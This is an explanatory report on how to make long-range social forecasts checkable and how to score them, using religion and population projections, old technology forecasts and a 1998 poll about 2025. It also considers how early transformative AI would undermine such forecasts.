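# Long-range social forecasts and scenario planning when transformative AI may arrive early

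## Long-range forecasts, scenarios and transformative AI: the basic ideas

Long-range forecasting means predicting what will happen ten or more years from now, ideally with a probability. Governments use such forecasts to plan pensions and schools, and companies use them when they build plants that will run for decades. Planners often combine forecasting with scenario planning, in which they describe several different futures and check how a plan would fare in each. Artificial intelligence has made both harder because it might transform society within a few years or not for decades, and a plan that suits one case can be useless in the other.

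### One question about 2050

One long-range forecasting question is whether Christians will still make up more than half of the US population in 2050. They made up about 64% in 2020, counting children, according to Pew Research Center's *Modeling the Future of Religion in America*. The report projects the population to 2070 in four scenarios, each with a different assumption about "switching", which means leaving one's childhood religion or joining a new one.

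| Assumption about switching | Christians fall below half | Christian share in 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady: 31% of people who grow up Christian leave by age 30, and 21% of those who grow up without a religion become Christian | by 2060 | 46% |
| Departures rise, but at least about half of those who grow up Christian stay | by 2050 | 39% |
| Departures keep rising without limit | by 2045 | 35% |
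| Nobody switches after 2020 | not by 2070 | 54% |

Each row is a projection. It shows what follows if certain assumptions hold, so it can be entirely correct even if the future it describes never happens. Pew's researchers wrote that the results are "not meant as predictions". They called the last row unrealistic and ran it to show the effect of age and birth rates alone.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with no "if" attached, such as a 60% chance (an illustrative figure) that Christians will be less than half of the population in 2050. To turn the table into a forecast, the forecaster has to judge how likely each set of assumptions is and leave some probability for futures that none of the four rows covers. Pew's researchers took a small step towards this when they judged that the second row fits recent patterns best, partly because the share who stay Christian had not fallen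 below about half in any of 79 other countries. That may already count as a forecast under the definitions in *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, a chapter from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, by which a projection becomes a forecast once somebody labels it "most likely". This standard is loose, because the most likely of four futures may have only a one-in-three chance.

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, used to test plans. For example, planners for a church that owns several thousand old buildings might take the steepest decline in the table and work out which congregations would close first, who would buy the land, and what would happen to the food banks in the basements. They could then check whether their building programme would survive that future, even if they didn't think it the most likely one. The IPCC chapter likewise describes projections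 as raw material for scenarios, and *Anticipating the Future* (2025), a glossary for users of population data, lists challenging assumptions and managing risk among the uses of scenarios. The term is used loosely, though, and Pew calls its four projections "scenarios".

Data since 2020 affect forecasts, projections and scenarios differently. Pew Research Center's *Religion Holds Steady in America*, from December 2025, reports that religious affiliation has barely changed in about five years, after decades of decline. Baptist News Global, citing Pew, puts the Christian share of adults at 64% in 2020 and 62% in 2025. A forecaster who had been nearly sure that Christians would lose their majority by 2050 should probably now be a little less sure. The projections need no correction, because they only described what would follow from their assumptions, and the church can keep using its scenario.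 It is hard to tell from five years whether the decline has really paused, because Pew's steady-switching projection, in which Christians lose 18 points over 50 years, also averages about two points every five years.

### Calibration, discrimination and baselines

Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts, so a single forecast about 2050 is not enough. If someone gives an event a 60% chance and it does not happen, that does not prove the forecaster made a mistake. Even over many forecasts, a forecaster can do well by one measure and badly by another.

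Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster gives to events and how often those events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

Suppose there are twenty disputed borders in the world, and five of them will move over the next 25 years. One forecaster looks up the base rate, meaning how often such borders have moved in comparable periods, finds that it is about a quarter, and gives every border 25%. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help a foreign ministry decide where to send observers, because every border got the same number. A second forecaster gives 80% to five borders, of which four move, and 7% to the other fifteen, of which one moves. These forecasts are also well calibrated, and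 the ministry can use them to choose which borders to observe. A third forecaster gives 60% to the five borders that move and 40% to the rest. This forecaster has good discrimination, having separated the two groups without error, but poor calibration, because the probabilities are far too close to 50%.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives an even simpler example of calibration without skill, in which a forecaster announces a 50% chance of heads before each toss of a fair coin. Easy questions can also make a forecaster look skilled, since anyone can correctly predict that the world will hold more than five billion people in ten years. Muehlhauser, who wrote the essay for a grant-making foundation, therefore wants every set of forecasts compared with a baseline, a simple rule that takes no skill to apply. Comparing forecasts with rules such as "nothing will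 change" or "the trend will continue" shows whether the forecaster has added anything.

Choosing a baseline takes some judgement. On the question about American Christians, the no-change rule gives a majority in 2050. The trend rule also gives a majority if the forecaster extends the recent rate at which people leave Christianity, but not if the forecaster extends the recent rise in that rate. A base rate would have to come from other countries, and Pew notes that many in Western Europe had overwhelming Christian majorities in the mid-twentieth century and have since lost them. A forecaster who chooses the baseline after the outcome is known can nearly always find one to beat, so the choice has to come beforehand. The next section, on writing checkable questions, gives the scoring formulas.

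### Why accuracy falls with distance

Most forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the standard reasons in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, including that small causes compound. A tiny error in a weather model's starting data, for example, grows until, within weeks, the simulated weather bears no relation to the real weather. In a class published by Edge (2015), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who measures the accuracy of political forecasts, passed on a comparison from Daniel Kahneman. A perfectly ordered deck of cards loses all its order after about seven shuffles, and one can ask of any subject how many shuffles lie between now and the forecast date. Skilled forecasters can see somewhat further ahead. In the same class, Tetlock said that superforecasters, generalists with a proven record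 in forecasting tournaments, were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 80.

Shocks also accumulate. An event with a 1% chance of happening in any one year, independently of other years, has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years and a 63% chance in a century. A forecaster looking one year ahead can ignore a dozen such events without much harm. Over thirty years, some of them will probably occur, and each may move the world away from the path the forecaster expected.

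Quantities that change slowly are easier to forecast far ahead, and population is the usual example. In 1958 UN demographers projected 6.28 billion people for the year 2000, which was 3.6% higher than the UN's figure of 6.06 billion four decades later (National Research Council, *Beyond Six Billion*, 2000). The main reason for this accuracy is that most people alive today will still be alive in three or four decades. Errors are larger for the age groups that depend most on future births or on death rates at old ages. In 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the UN put the number of children under five 12% too high and the number of people over 80 12% too low. For people between about 15 and 64, who had all been born when the projections were made, the projections for major regions came within 2%.

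Projections of world population look more accurate than they should because overestimates for some countries cancel underestimates for others. For individual countries, the average error was under 5% at five years and 17% at thirty. Over a century, even projections of the world total become unstable, because most of the people they count have not been born yet. In 2019 the UN expected the population to be 10.9 billion in 2100 and still rising. In 2022 it expected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the 2080s. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) uses this change as a warning about very long projections. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

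### Sceptics and moderates

Almost nobody doubts that forecasts become less accurate over longer periods, but people disagree about how fast accuracy falls and whether anything useful remains after ten or twenty-five years. Tetlock and colleagues call the two camps Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists. This report calls them "sceptics" and "moderates".

Sceptics hold that long-range political forecasting is futile. In their view, complex societies react to changes too small to measure, and once events leave their expected course, nobody can tell whether they will return to it or move further away. They conclude that any forecaster with a good long-range record has been lucky. In an interview with The Global Observatory, Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the former trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, drew the practical conclusion that it makes no sense to predict which truck will bring down a fragile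 bridge, and that one should build a safer bridge instead. Similarly, a person with two kidneys has no need to forecast the loss of one.

Moderates expect pockets of predictability, because many social systems have forces that pull them back towards where they were, and some shocks give warning. Tetlock and colleagues draw a comparison with engineering. An engineer who knows the slope, the soil and the foundations can say which houses on a hill are in more danger of sliding and how fast the danger is growing, though not the day on which a house will slide. Moderates think experts might make similar forecasts about, say, the spread of nuclear weapons. They don't expect this to work for everything, and they readily concede that it won't work for naming the US president 25 years ahead.

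Taleb's advice is good for a town with one bridge, but a country with ten thousand bridges and money to rebuild fifty has to choose which fifty, and that choice depends on some estimate of which are most likely to fall. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) argue against Taleb that preparing for every conceivable disaster costs too much, so planners must rank the disasters, and any ranking involves probabilities whether or not the planners write them down. They also ask what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 on hearing that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%.

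Advocates of forecasting tournaments also concede that their evidence has limits. Tournament forecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved soon and asked about outcomes the question writers judged to have a 10% to 90% chance. For rarer events, there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of training and selecting forecasters to shrink towards zero, and neither the advocates nor their critics know how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears.

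The evidence has not settled this debate. Muehlhauser found that most writers on either side argue from anecdotes, citing a few old predictions that look brilliant or absurd. Sceptics can also dismiss a successful forecast as luck, while moderates can blame a failed one on rushed forecasters or an immature science.

### Transformative AI

In this report, transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term is defined by AI's effects, unlike artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a system that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people, and superintelligence, which means a system that far exceeds people at such work. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, points out that AI could transform society without being either, for instance if a set of narrow systems automated a large fraction of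 present-day work.

Writers define transformative AI differently, so two people who expect exactly the same events can give very different dates for its arrival. Convergence Analysis counts AI that causes significant, irreversible changes across all of society. The research group Epoch counts AI that would bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution if people deployed it widely. A system that had not yet left the laboratory could therefore meet Epoch's definition but not Convergence Analysis's. Writers also disagree about how much automation is needed. The researcher Ben Garfinkel suggests near-complete automation of human tasks as the mark of a revolution, while a team at Google DeepMind thought that rapid social change might already begin with general systems that outperform half of skilled adults.

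An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. Someone with short timelines thinks transformative AI will probably arrive within about ten years. Informed people disagree by decades about the date, which affects how to prepare. Convergence Analysis observes that a century's notice would leave plenty of time for research, whereas two years' notice might call for drastic action across the world at once.

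Short timelines also undermine the ordinary tools of long-range forecasting. Pew's researchers say they did not design their projections to model "dramatic events", and they list wars and economic depressions among the things that could disrupt the projections. Most forecasters assume, without saying so, that no such events will happen. Even population forecasts depend on this assumption. Demographers can count on today's thirty-year-olds being alive in 2050 only because death rates usually change slowly, but one of Convergence Analysis's examples of transformative AI is a virus, designed with AI's help, that kills nearly everyone.

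The same assumption limits what we can learn from old forecasts. The UN's 1958 projection did well over four decades, but like every other successful long-range forecast, it was tested only in a period when no machine took over most human work. The accuracy of these forecasts is evidence about futures like that period, and it is of very little use for judging forecasts of a future in which machines do take over most work. Tetlock and colleagues concede a similar limit to their own 25-year results. The period they studied was fairly placid, and they acknowledge that a single nuclear war at the wrong moment would have made their best forecasters less accurate than the rest.

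They also argue that giving past accuracy no weight makes sense only if one is certain that an abrupt break has made it worthless, and nobody has grounds for that certainty about AI. Past accuracy should count in proportion to the chance that no break comes before the date being forecast. Pew's table for 2050 can be used much as it stands by someone who thinks transformative AI is a century off, but someone who expects transformative AI by 2035 has to guess what people will believe in a kind of society that no one has seen. The only base rate for that guess comes from the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

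## How to make a decades-ahead prediction checkable, and how to score it

A prediction about 2050 is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill unless people in 2050 can agree on whether it came true. That takes preparation, because by then the forecaster may be dead, the words may have changed meaning, and nobody may still be collecting the relevant data. Forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s seldom prepared for this, and most rules for writing a checkable forecast are meant to prevent the problems found in theirs.

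### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser looked for studies that had checked large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and concluded in 2019 that it was hard to learn much from them. The forecasts were often too vague to score. In 1964 forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how often a weather forecast must be right to count as reliable. They also expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much more useful, because anyone can look up the actual figure (about 370) and mark the forecast wrong.

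Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1967, forecasters predicted that the US would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers who tried to check this found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people from age 15.

Few of the old forecasters gave probabilities. Most wrote "likely" or "possibly", or gave no hint of their confidence, so their hit rates are hard to judge. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a fine result if they were 50% sure of each but a poor one if they were 90% sure. Muehlhauser could also rarely find a baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time. The forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check the results.

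For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which Muehlhauser requested, Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins could establish the outcomes of only 435, and 41% of those needed moderate or extensive interpretation. Several forecasts were about gross national product, a term that went out of use in the 1990s, and others were about the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia. To treat vague words consistently, Mullins's team used a dictionary in which "few" means three, "soon" means one to five years and "significant" means more than 15%. The team treated both "likely" and "will" as a plain yes, which discarded any confidence the forecasters had expressed.

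Mullins counted a forecast as a success if it missed the event's actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A ten-year forecast could therefore be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. About a third of the forecasts succeeded at every distance: 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The widening window hides a fall in accuracy, because it makes longer forecasts easier to get right by chance. By Mullins's own figures, a random guess would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty.

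The comparison of methods has similar problems. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for forecasts from expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report, so the difference could be due to the method, the people or the subjects they chose. The statistical test also doesn't support Mullins's conclusion that every method beat random guessing, which would succeed 21% of the time overall. The test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and the lack of such a result doesn't show that the method was better.

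Muehlhauser found another flaw after the study was finished. Mullins had treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the deep-space antennas that would be standing at three sites in 1985. Mullins scored this as a 13-year error because the antennas were already there in 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, though other researchers could regrade its forecasts.

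Mullins had used the same approach in 2012 on technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. That study did find that forecasts beyond ten years were less accurate than shorter ones, and that numerical methods did best. Mullins also warned against forecasts that lack dates, measures and testable events, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

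### Rewriting one prediction

Suppose a commentator writes, "In the coming decades populism will hollow out the European Union, and the big countries will go their own way." Many readers would agree, and in 2050 the commentator could probably defend the prediction whatever had happened.

The first step in rewriting the sentence is to split it into single claims. There are at least four: populist parties will grow stronger, the EU will lose power or money, large members will leave, and the populists will be the cause. Mullins's team also split compound forecasts into separate ones, and left out forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen", since nobody could verify them.

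A forecaster who cares about the cause can instead make a conditional forecast, such as the chance that a large member leaves the EU if populist parties win a third of the seats in the European Parliament. Comparing this with the chance if they win fewer seats still doesn't measure the populists' effect, because a long economic slump might cause both the votes and the exit. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates. A forecaster who believes that mandates save lives may still predict more deaths if there is a mandate, because governments impose mandates when deaths are high.

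We can now add a date and a probability to the claim about big countries. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reproduces the form that staff fill in at the foundation where Muehlhauser worked: "With X% confidence, I predict that", followed by the claim and a deadline. The form's instructions recommend a calendar date over a phrase like "in 1 year", which loses its meaning when someone copies the claim elsewhere. The finished claim might look like this, with an illustrative probability.

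| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | By the end of 31 December 2050, at least one of Germany, France, Italy and Spain will have left the European Union |
| Probability | 10% |
| Situation when written | All four are members |
| What counts as leaving | Withdrawal has taken legal effect; a referendum or a notice of withdrawal is not enough |
| Source | The EU's official list of members |
| Fallback | The official gazette of the country concerned, then a majority of the graders |
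| If the EU is replaced | Membership of the body that takes over its treaties counts as membership; if nothing takes them over, the claim is true |
| If a country splits | The part that keeps the country's seat at the United Nations counts as the country |
| Baseline | No change: all four stay |

Brexit shows why the rule about legal effect matters. Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016 but didn't leave until 31 January 2020, so without the rule, graders could have argued for years about whether a prediction that it would leave by 2018 had come true. The row on the situation at the time of writing prevents confusion about what a forecast meant. In 1964, forecasters predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The bazooka had been in use since 1942, so Mullins's researchers assumed that they must have misread the forecast.

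A prediction that the EU will "hollow out" needs a measure. One candidate is the EU's budget as a share of its members' gross national income, which is now roughly 1%. The prediction could be that this share will be below 0.5% in 2050. Statisticians may well have replaced gross national income by then, as they replaced gross national product, so the criteria should require graders to use the nearest official successor. The criteria should also specify what to do if two good sources disagree. Mullins's team averaged the sources when they were close.

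Tetlock and colleagues describe a test for the finished wording of a question: a clairvoyant should be able to answer it without asking what any of it means. The test is hard to pass. In the 1980s and 1990s, they asked experts whether various countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion as evidence. They later admitted that some of their criteria had failed the test, and checked how much their results changed when they recoded the disputed outcomes.

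Some claims are hard to measure, such as "the EU will matter less in world affairs". For these, the forecaster can give examples of what would and would not satisfy the claim and name judges to decide. Muehlhauser cites a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether two companies would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people were to decide, and three physicists would vote if they disagreed. This method is expensive, and it makes the forecast partly about the judges' psychology. Over 25 years some judges will also die or lose interest, so a long-range question needs a rule for replacing them.

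But a forecaster who leaves such claims out and predicts only official statistics may build an excellent record on questions nobody needed answered. Muehlhauser admits that colleagues at the foundation word most of their forecasts loosely, because the things that matter most to a grant would take too much work to state precisely. For the EU, it seems sensible to use a few measurable claims and one question for judges.

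The last step is for several people to grade each claim separately, without knowing who wrote it or what probability the author gave, because graders who admire a forecaster tend to read ambiguous predictions generously. Graders should be able to answer "cannot be decided", and whoever publishes the results should report how often they did. Otherwise, failed predictions can be put in that category without readers noticing.

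Authors who grade their own predictions can commit in advance to leaving them unedited. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions in January 2018, some running to 2050, and in *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019) he promised to grade them every year and never edit the original post. This stops an author from rewriting a prediction after the event, but not from reading it generously when grading it. Most disputes over the records of famous futurists centre on such generous readings.

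### Why detail makes a story less likely

Breaking a story into separate claims also shows how improbable the whole story is. If a detailed account of Europe in 2050 contains twelve independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all twelve are true is 0.8^12, or about 7%. Each added detail lowers that chance, even though it may make the story more convincing to a reader.

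The claims in a real story are rarely independent. If the euro breaks up, Italy becomes more likely to leave it, so the forecaster should multiply the chance of the first event by the chance of the second given the first. The result can be much higher than if the claims were treated as independent, but it can't exceed the probability of the least likely claim, so a story made of claims that are each 80% likely can be at most 80% likely.

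A story can still have value when the whole of it is unlikely to come true. If it makes twelve independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, there is a 79% chance that at least nine will be true. The author could then be "mostly right" even though the story as a whole is false, which is another reason to score the claims one by one.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each claim and its outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

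Brier score = average of (p − o)²

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2018. Assad was still president then, so the forecast scores 0.6², or 0.36. If he had lost office in time, it would have scored 0.4², or 0.16. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Some writers add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles all these figures.

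Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes an event has probability p but reports q. Their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Their choice of q affects only the second term, which is smallest when q equals p.

Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". The unsquared gap is not proper. A forecaster who believed 70% would expect an average gap of 0.42 after writing 70% but only 0.30 after writing 100%, so they would do best to exaggerate. Muehlhauser found that some studies whose organisers planned to check their forecasts used scoring rules that did not reliably reward honesty.

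The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. The two rules differ most on rare events. If a disaster happens that one forecaster put at 1% and another at 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. In the data that Friedman and colleagues used, 19% of the forecasts were at 0% or 100%, and they had to change these to 1% and 99% before applying the logarithmic rule.

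For long-range forecasts, it seems best to report both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and to forbid forecasts of 0% and 100% from the start. The Brier score is easier to understand and limits the penalty for any one bad forecast, but it barely distinguishes a small risk from a tiny one, and that difference may be what a planner most needs to know.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score can be split into three parts, once the scorer has grouped together all claims that received the same probability:

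Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

- Calibration error is the squared gap between the probability given to a group and the share of the group that came true, averaged over all claims.
- Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.
- Resolution is the squared gap between the share that came true in each group and the share that came true overall, again averaged over all claims. It measures discrimination and has nothing to do with resolution criteria.

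If four of 20 claims about changes by 2050 come true, the base rate is 20% and the uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Four forecasters might do as follows.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on the four that come true, 10% on the rest | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.026 | 0.16 |
| 20% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| "Nothing changes": 0% on everything | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 | infinite |
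| 80% on everything | 0.36 | 0 | 0.52 | 1.33 |

Predicting no change gets a Brier score only a little worse than giving every claim the base rate, and much better than the confident storyteller in the last row. Anyone could have scored 0.20 here by predicting no change, although that score sounds respectable because it is better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

The forecaster in the top row separated the claims perfectly and loses points only for being too cautious. But this small calibration error may be due to chance. If four events each had a 70% chance, all four would happen 24% of the time, so four events are too few to tell whether 70% was too low. The split also becomes misleading when the groups are very small. If a forecaster gives every claim a different probability, each claim is its own group, and the formula gives perfect resolution regardless of the forecaster's skill.

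With more data, splitting the score into calibration and discrimination can show what goes wrong as forecasts reach further ahead. Muehlhauser reports similarly split scores from Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts. The experts' calibration error was 0.023 for forecasts one or two years ahead and 0.026 for longer ones, mostly three to five years. These are squared gaps, so the experts were off by about 15 and 16 percentage points. Their discrimination score fell by about a fifth, from 0.027 to 0.021. Over these few years, then, the experts became somewhat worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, while their overall confidence stayed about as accurate. Muehlhauser had expected a larger decline.

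### Why twenty claims may count as three

Twenty claims about Europe in 2050 do not provide twenty separate tests of a forecaster. A long depression could break up the euro, bring populists to power and push Italy out of the EU, and a forecaster who failed to expect the depression would be wrong about all three. A common formula gives the number of independent claims that would carry the same information about the forecaster's average score:

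effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of claims and r is the correlation between the scores on any two of them. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which shrinks more slowly as items are added if the items are correlated. With 20 claims and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 20 divided by 6.7, or about three. Adding more claims of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand claims are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones.

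In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a veteran of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, estimates that it takes about 100 distinct questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. A book about one country in one year will never contain that many. The forecaster would have to spread the claims over many countries, subjects and dates. Even then, a world war or the arrival of transformative AI could upset forecasts everywhere at once.

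The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes the same correlation between every pair of claims. That correlation is also partly a guess, since we can observe only one history. A cautious analyst will lean towards the smaller number. Friedman and colleagues had 888,328 forecasts, but many were updates or answers to the same question, so they based their statistical tests on the 380 questions.

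### Scoring before the outcome is known

People deciding in 2026 which forecasts about 2050 to believe need a way to check them before 2050. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a small panel of experts which research on AI forecasting should come first. The panel's highest priorities included ways to validate forecasts that had only partly resolved.

A forecast's logical consistency can be checked immediately. Tetlock and colleagues describe forecasters who convert a 1% annual risk into a risk over a century by adding, which gives 100%, or by averaging, which gives 1%. The correct answer is 63%. Checking for these mistakes can reveal a faulty method, but it can't show whether the annual risk was right to begin with.

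A forecaster can also set intermediate checkpoints. Someone who gives a 10% chance that a large country will leave the EU by 2050 might add probabilities that a party in favour of leaving will head one of the four governments by 2032, and that one of the four will hold a referendum by 2038. These forecasts can be checked early enough to affect how much people trust the one for 2050. But a checkpoint is informative only if it is closely connected with the final outcome, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive". For example, a party in favour of leaving might take office and then decide to stay. A forecaster might also be good at reading next year's polls but have no insight into the next generation. It is still unclear how far short-run skill carries over to long-run forecasts.

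Karger and colleagues propose a way to score forecasts without knowing the outcome. They divide forecasters with strong records into separate groups, ask each person to predict another group's median forecast, and pay more for closer predictions. If the other group is skilled and hard-working, a forecaster's best guess at its median is their own best guess at the truth.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can settle on an answer that took little or no work. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with the number of people pandemics will kill over the next century. Everyone might do no work and answer zero, do a quick search and answer 100 million, or build careful models and answer 500 million. In each case they agree, so nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. In this simple example, the low-effort answers stop being stable if everybody knows that at least one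 participant always does the work, the prize is worth the effort, and all expect careful work to lead to the same figure.

Forecasters might also collude, shift their answers towards a bias they expect in others, or ignore something that only they know. Using large teams makes the last problem less likely. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

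To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions on topics such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. They told one group that prizes would depend on their Brier scores, a second that prizes would depend on how close their forecasts were to those of a superforecaster panel, and a third that winners would be drawn at random. The first two groups did almost equally well on the main measure of error (−0.53 and −0.52, where lower is better), and the third did worse (−0.34). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the panel group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

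All ten questions came due within a month, so the experiment shows that the method can make people try harder on short-range questions. It can't show that skilled forecasters who agree about 2050 are right. For example, forecasters in 1985 who all expected the Soviet Union to last until 2000 would have predicted one another's answers very well, but they would have been wrong, because it dissolved in 1991.

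### Do the numbers give false precision?

Many analysts object to putting numerical probabilities on such forecasts because a number makes a hunch look like a measurement. Keynes wrote of such uncertain matters that "We simply do not know", and a leading textbook on intelligence work raises the question of how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction.

Readers can misunderstand a probability expressed in words. According to Friedman and colleagues, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1961 put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%, but their report to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

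If the objection is right and the extra detail in a numerical forecast is empty, removing it should not make the forecast less accurate. Friedman and colleagues tested this by rounding the Good Judgment Project's forecasts from 2011 to 2015 to the middle of a few broad ranges, then measuring how much the rounding worsened the Brier score on each question. They repeated the test with different numbers of ranges. Two ranges correspond to phrases like "we judge", which mean only that something is more likely than not. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a list of agreed expressions such as "unlikely" and "very likely".

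| Number of ranges | All forecasters: mean loss (median) | Superforecasters: mean loss (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 31% (22%) | 562% (142%) |
| Three | 12% (7%) | 236% (55%) |
| Seven | 2% (1%) | 40% (10%) |

The percentages for superforecasters are large partly because their scores were already close to zero. Even so, rounding hurt the best forecasters most, which suggests their precision was real. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 ranges. Training in probability was associated with greater useful precision, while education and skill with numbers made little difference once the researchers controlled for accuracy, so the benefit was not confined to mathematicians.

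The critics are partly right. Rounding forecasts to seven well-defined expressions made them only slightly less accurate across all forecasters, so most of the loss of accuracy comes from expressions that are very broad or undefined. Friedman and colleagues also found that rounding improved the average logarithmic score of ordinary forecasters' most extreme probabilities, those nearest 0% and 100%, because these forecasters had been overconfident.

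The forecasts in this study had an average horizon of only 76 days, so we can't tell from it how precise a 25-year forecast should be, though it should probably be less precise than a forecast about next spring. A long-range forecaster might reasonably use steps of ten percentage points, with finer steps only for small risks, where the difference between 1% and 10% can determine whether a government prepares at all.

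## What became of detailed predictions published decades ago

Researchers, journalists and futurists have graded many old predictions, and the share they count as right ranges from 3% to nearly 90%. Predictors differ in skill, but much of that range comes from which predictions the graders picked and what they accepted as a success, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows both.

### What Americans in 1998 expected of 2025

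In 1998, Gallup and USA Today asked 1,055 Americans by telephone what life would be like in 2025. Evans and Saad, in *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results*, list the answers to about thirty questions but don't grade them one by one. These twelve are clear enough to grade now.

| Prediction for 2025 | Share who expected it | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| A deadly new disease emerges | 76% | Yes: COVID-19 |
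| The US elects a Black president | 69% | Yes: Barack Obama won in 2008 |
| The US elects a woman president | 66% | No |
| People routinely live to 100 | 61% | No: US life expectancy is about 79 |
| A cure for AIDS | 60% | No: drugs control the virus, but patients must keep taking them |
| A cure for cancer | 59% | No: doctors can cure some cancers but not others |
| The crime rate gets worse | 57% | No: the rate of reported violent crime fell by more than a third |
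| Online shopping replaces shops | 56% | No: it makes up about a sixth of retail sales |
| A nuclear strike | 48% | No |
| Most people work for themselves | 34% | No: roughly one worker in ten does |
| Ordinary Americans travel in space | 29% | No |
| Contact with aliens | 26% | No |

The majority was right about six of the twelve. Someone who predicted that none of them would happen would have been right about ten. The choice of items affects the result a little. CNN (2025) reports that most respondents also expected gay marriage to be legal and commonplace, and adding that item would give the majority seven of thirteen.

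The percentages in the table are the shares of people who expected each outcome, not the probabilities they assigned to it. Someone who thought a woman president 55% likely and someone who was certain of it would both have said they expected one. The share would have been 100% if all 1,055 people had put the chance at 60%, and zero if they had all put it at 40%. So we can't calculate Brier scores from this poll or tell how confident Americans were that there would be a cure for cancer.

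The shares may still carry some information about which events were more likely. The two events that happened had the two highest shares of the twelve, which would occur by chance one time in 66. But two events are a very small sample, and anyone picking the items today already knows the outcomes.

Many of the other questions have no clear answer. About two-thirds of respondents expected an environmental catastrophe, and 51% thought the US might be in a full-scale war by 2025. Whether they were right depends on how bad an oil spill must be to count as a catastrophe and whether the invasion of Iraq counts as a full-scale war, and the pollsters set no criteria for either.

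### Joseph Coates's report on 2025

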